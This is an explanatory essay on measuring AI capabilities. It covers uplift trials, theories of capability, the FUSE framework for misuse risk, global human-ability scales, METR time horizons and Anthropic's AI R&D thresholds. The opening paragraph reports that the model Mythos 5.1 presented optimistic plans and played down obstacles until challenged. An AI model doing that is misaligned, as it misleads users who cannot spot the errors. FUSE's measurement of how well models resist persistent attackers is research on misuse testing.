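Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest why a model's knowledge may not reach its user. The model presented optimistic plans and played down obstacles until someone challenged it, then readily revised the plans. Users who knew what to challenge caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. A group of Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that got useful answers. An exam removes both difficulties because the examiner asks the right questions and marks the answers.

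Users' impressions are a poor substitute for a control group. Mowshowitz quotes a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2, in which 27 of 32 participant responses described the task as impossible in 16 hours without the model. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Participants may have been right that they couldn't have written their reports without the model, but that doesn't mean the reports would work.

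Examinations are still useful because controlled trials take months, and a model may be out of date by the time one ends. A developer can run an examination in a day and add safeguards if the score is high. A false alarm then leads to some unnecessary restrictions. A high score is much easier to defend as a reason for caution than as a measurement of how much the model would help.

### Stating what the capability is

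Evaluators could avoid some of these mistakes by deciding in advance what would count as having a capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that every score already depends on such a theory, usually unstated. Averaging treats every question as equally informative, while item response theory allows for differences between questions. Other theories describe separate skills, some of which may be prerequisites for others.

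The choice between theories affects what an evaluator can rule out after a failure. Jo and Wilson describe two ways in which skills can combine. If a task needs both skill A and skill B, a model that lacks either one will fail unless it guesses correctly. If either skill is enough, the evaluator has to show that the model lacks both to rule out success. In the boat example, somebody working alone must be able to work out the timber, but with a helper, either the model or the helper can do the arithmetic. An evaluator who writes down the first theory and means to apply the result to teams can at least see the mismatch.

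Jo and Wilson also object that theories designed for people treat errors as random, whereas wording, settings and context shift a model's results systematically. They propose adding a term for these shifts to the usual formulas, and a form on which evaluators record their assumptions. The form would help readers find weak assumptions but wouldn't correct them. To estimate a model's ability under their scheme, an evaluator must assume that the effects of different wordings average out to zero over the ways people would naturally phrase a question, but nobody has a random sample of those phrasings.

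*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a theory of this kind. It defines dangerous capability as a model's ability to help an attacker who has some general scientific knowledge but no expertise. It divides this into what the model knows, how well the service resists a persistent attacker, and how usable the harmful content is when the model complies. It reports these, along with how often the model doesn't comply, without combining them into one score.

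A single score for average harm can obscure how useful a model would be to a persistent attacker. In an invented example, one model complies with 5 per cent of harmful requests and gives answers with a severity of 80 out of 100, while another complies with 40 per cent and gives answers with a severity of 30. Multiplying compliance rate by severity gives an average harm of 4 for the first model and 12 for the second. But an attacker who can try a hundred times would probably prefer the first, because about five attempts would succeed and the answers would be more severe than any from the second.

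Jin and colleagues tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in their resistance to misuse, and the more resistant models gave no less usable answers when their safeguards failed. Newer models in every family scored higher on knowledge than older ones. Jin and colleagues take the correlations between knowledge, resistance and severity, which were between 0.33 and 0.56, as evidence that the three are distinct. With only 12 models, however, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.8. The case for separating the three depends more on the argument that they are different stages of misuse than on these figures.

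A more basic problem with the severity scores is that nobody tried to follow the answers, so the scores, like the virology examination, can't show how much a novice would achieve. An AI judge assigned them by reading the answers, and it rated the answers 18 points higher on a 100-point scale than three human experts did. It ranked them in roughly the same order as the experts (a correlation of 0.63), so Jin and colleagues use its scores only to compare models.

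### Placing models on a scale of human ability

Expert averages are also a shaky yardstick because they depend on which experts took the test. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to use everyone in the world as the reference group. If p is the share of the world's population who could answer a question, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

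With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand could answer is at level 3. Romero and colleagues use separate scales for 18 kinds of demand, such as reasoning, comprehension and knowledge, and estimate each scale's base from human results.

No random sample of humanity has taken any of these tests, so researchers start with published results from school assessments such as PISA, open reasoning tests and a large British health study. They describe each test's participants to a language model and ask it to estimate how the whole world would have done. To check this method, they had the model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best versions of the method made small errors. This check is reasonable within the samples, but it can't confirm the estimates for people whom none of the tests reached.

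After calibration, current AI systems ranked higher relative to people on the knowledge scale than on the others. This fits the contrast between virology examinations and laboratory trials, and is a good reason to report several abilities instead of calling a model "expert-level".

The scale is less suited to the most serious thresholds. If 80 of the world's 8 billion people have the expertise that CB-2 describes, that is one person in 100 million, or level 8 with a base of 10. Romero and colleagues' scale stops at level 5, and school tests contain almost no information about differences among the world's leading specialists. A language model can extrapolate much more plausibly from teenagers' science results to retired farmers than to those specialists.

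### How well human time predicts success

The best defence of human yardsticks is that the feared harms involve tasks that people do now. A developer who wants to know whether a model could replace a specialist eventually has to compare it with specialists. Romero and colleagues add that policymakers and the public have good intuitions about what people can do, and compare their approach to horsepower, which let engineers describe mills in terms of a familiar animal. The comparison also illustrates a limit of human yardsticks, since a 10-horsepower engine can't necessarily do everything that ten horses can.

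METR's measure, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced, is the most developed yardstick of this kind. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher calls it the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, times them on each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits the formula

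log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. This is a form of item response theory in which human time takes the place of difficulty. If every doubling of the time halves the odds of success, a model with a two-hour horizon has these chances:

| Human time | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
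|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% |

The model's two-hour horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the tasks formed a perfect Guttman scale, it would pass every shorter task and fail every longer one, but it still completes one 16-hour task in nine. A developer therefore can't use the two-hour horizon to rule out success at a 16-hour task.

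Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ in how hard they are for an AI system. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So human time predicted its average success quite well, but not which tasks it would complete.

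Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked how well the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, the latest from May 2026. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a curve and let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Overall, human time was a good guide. But the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that took two. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

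The human times are also uncertain. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid measurements and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. As with ImageNet scores, comparisons between models are much more reliable than absolute levels, but a safety threshold depends on the absolute level.

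The more urgent problem is that there are almost no tasks left that the best models fail. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR staff member notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved over 80 per cent of the tasks. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but the 95 per cent interval extended to 60 hours, and ruling out a capability depends on that upper end. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and probably cost more than a million dollars. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026.

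In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did better at coding than at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model's time horizon on software tasks would therefore be a poor guide to how well it chooses what to research, even if both kinds of task took a person the same time.

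Anthropic no longer gives much weight to its own automated tests of AI research, because recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, it asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully do an entry-level colleague's job, and they said no. For Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model and on whether AI had doubled the company's pace of progress for a sustained period. These methods assess the work itself, so they don't assume that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AI, but outsiders can't easily check them. In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should have counted Mythos 5.2 as crossing the threshold. METR's estimate is too uncertain to prove him right or to rule out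 a doubling.
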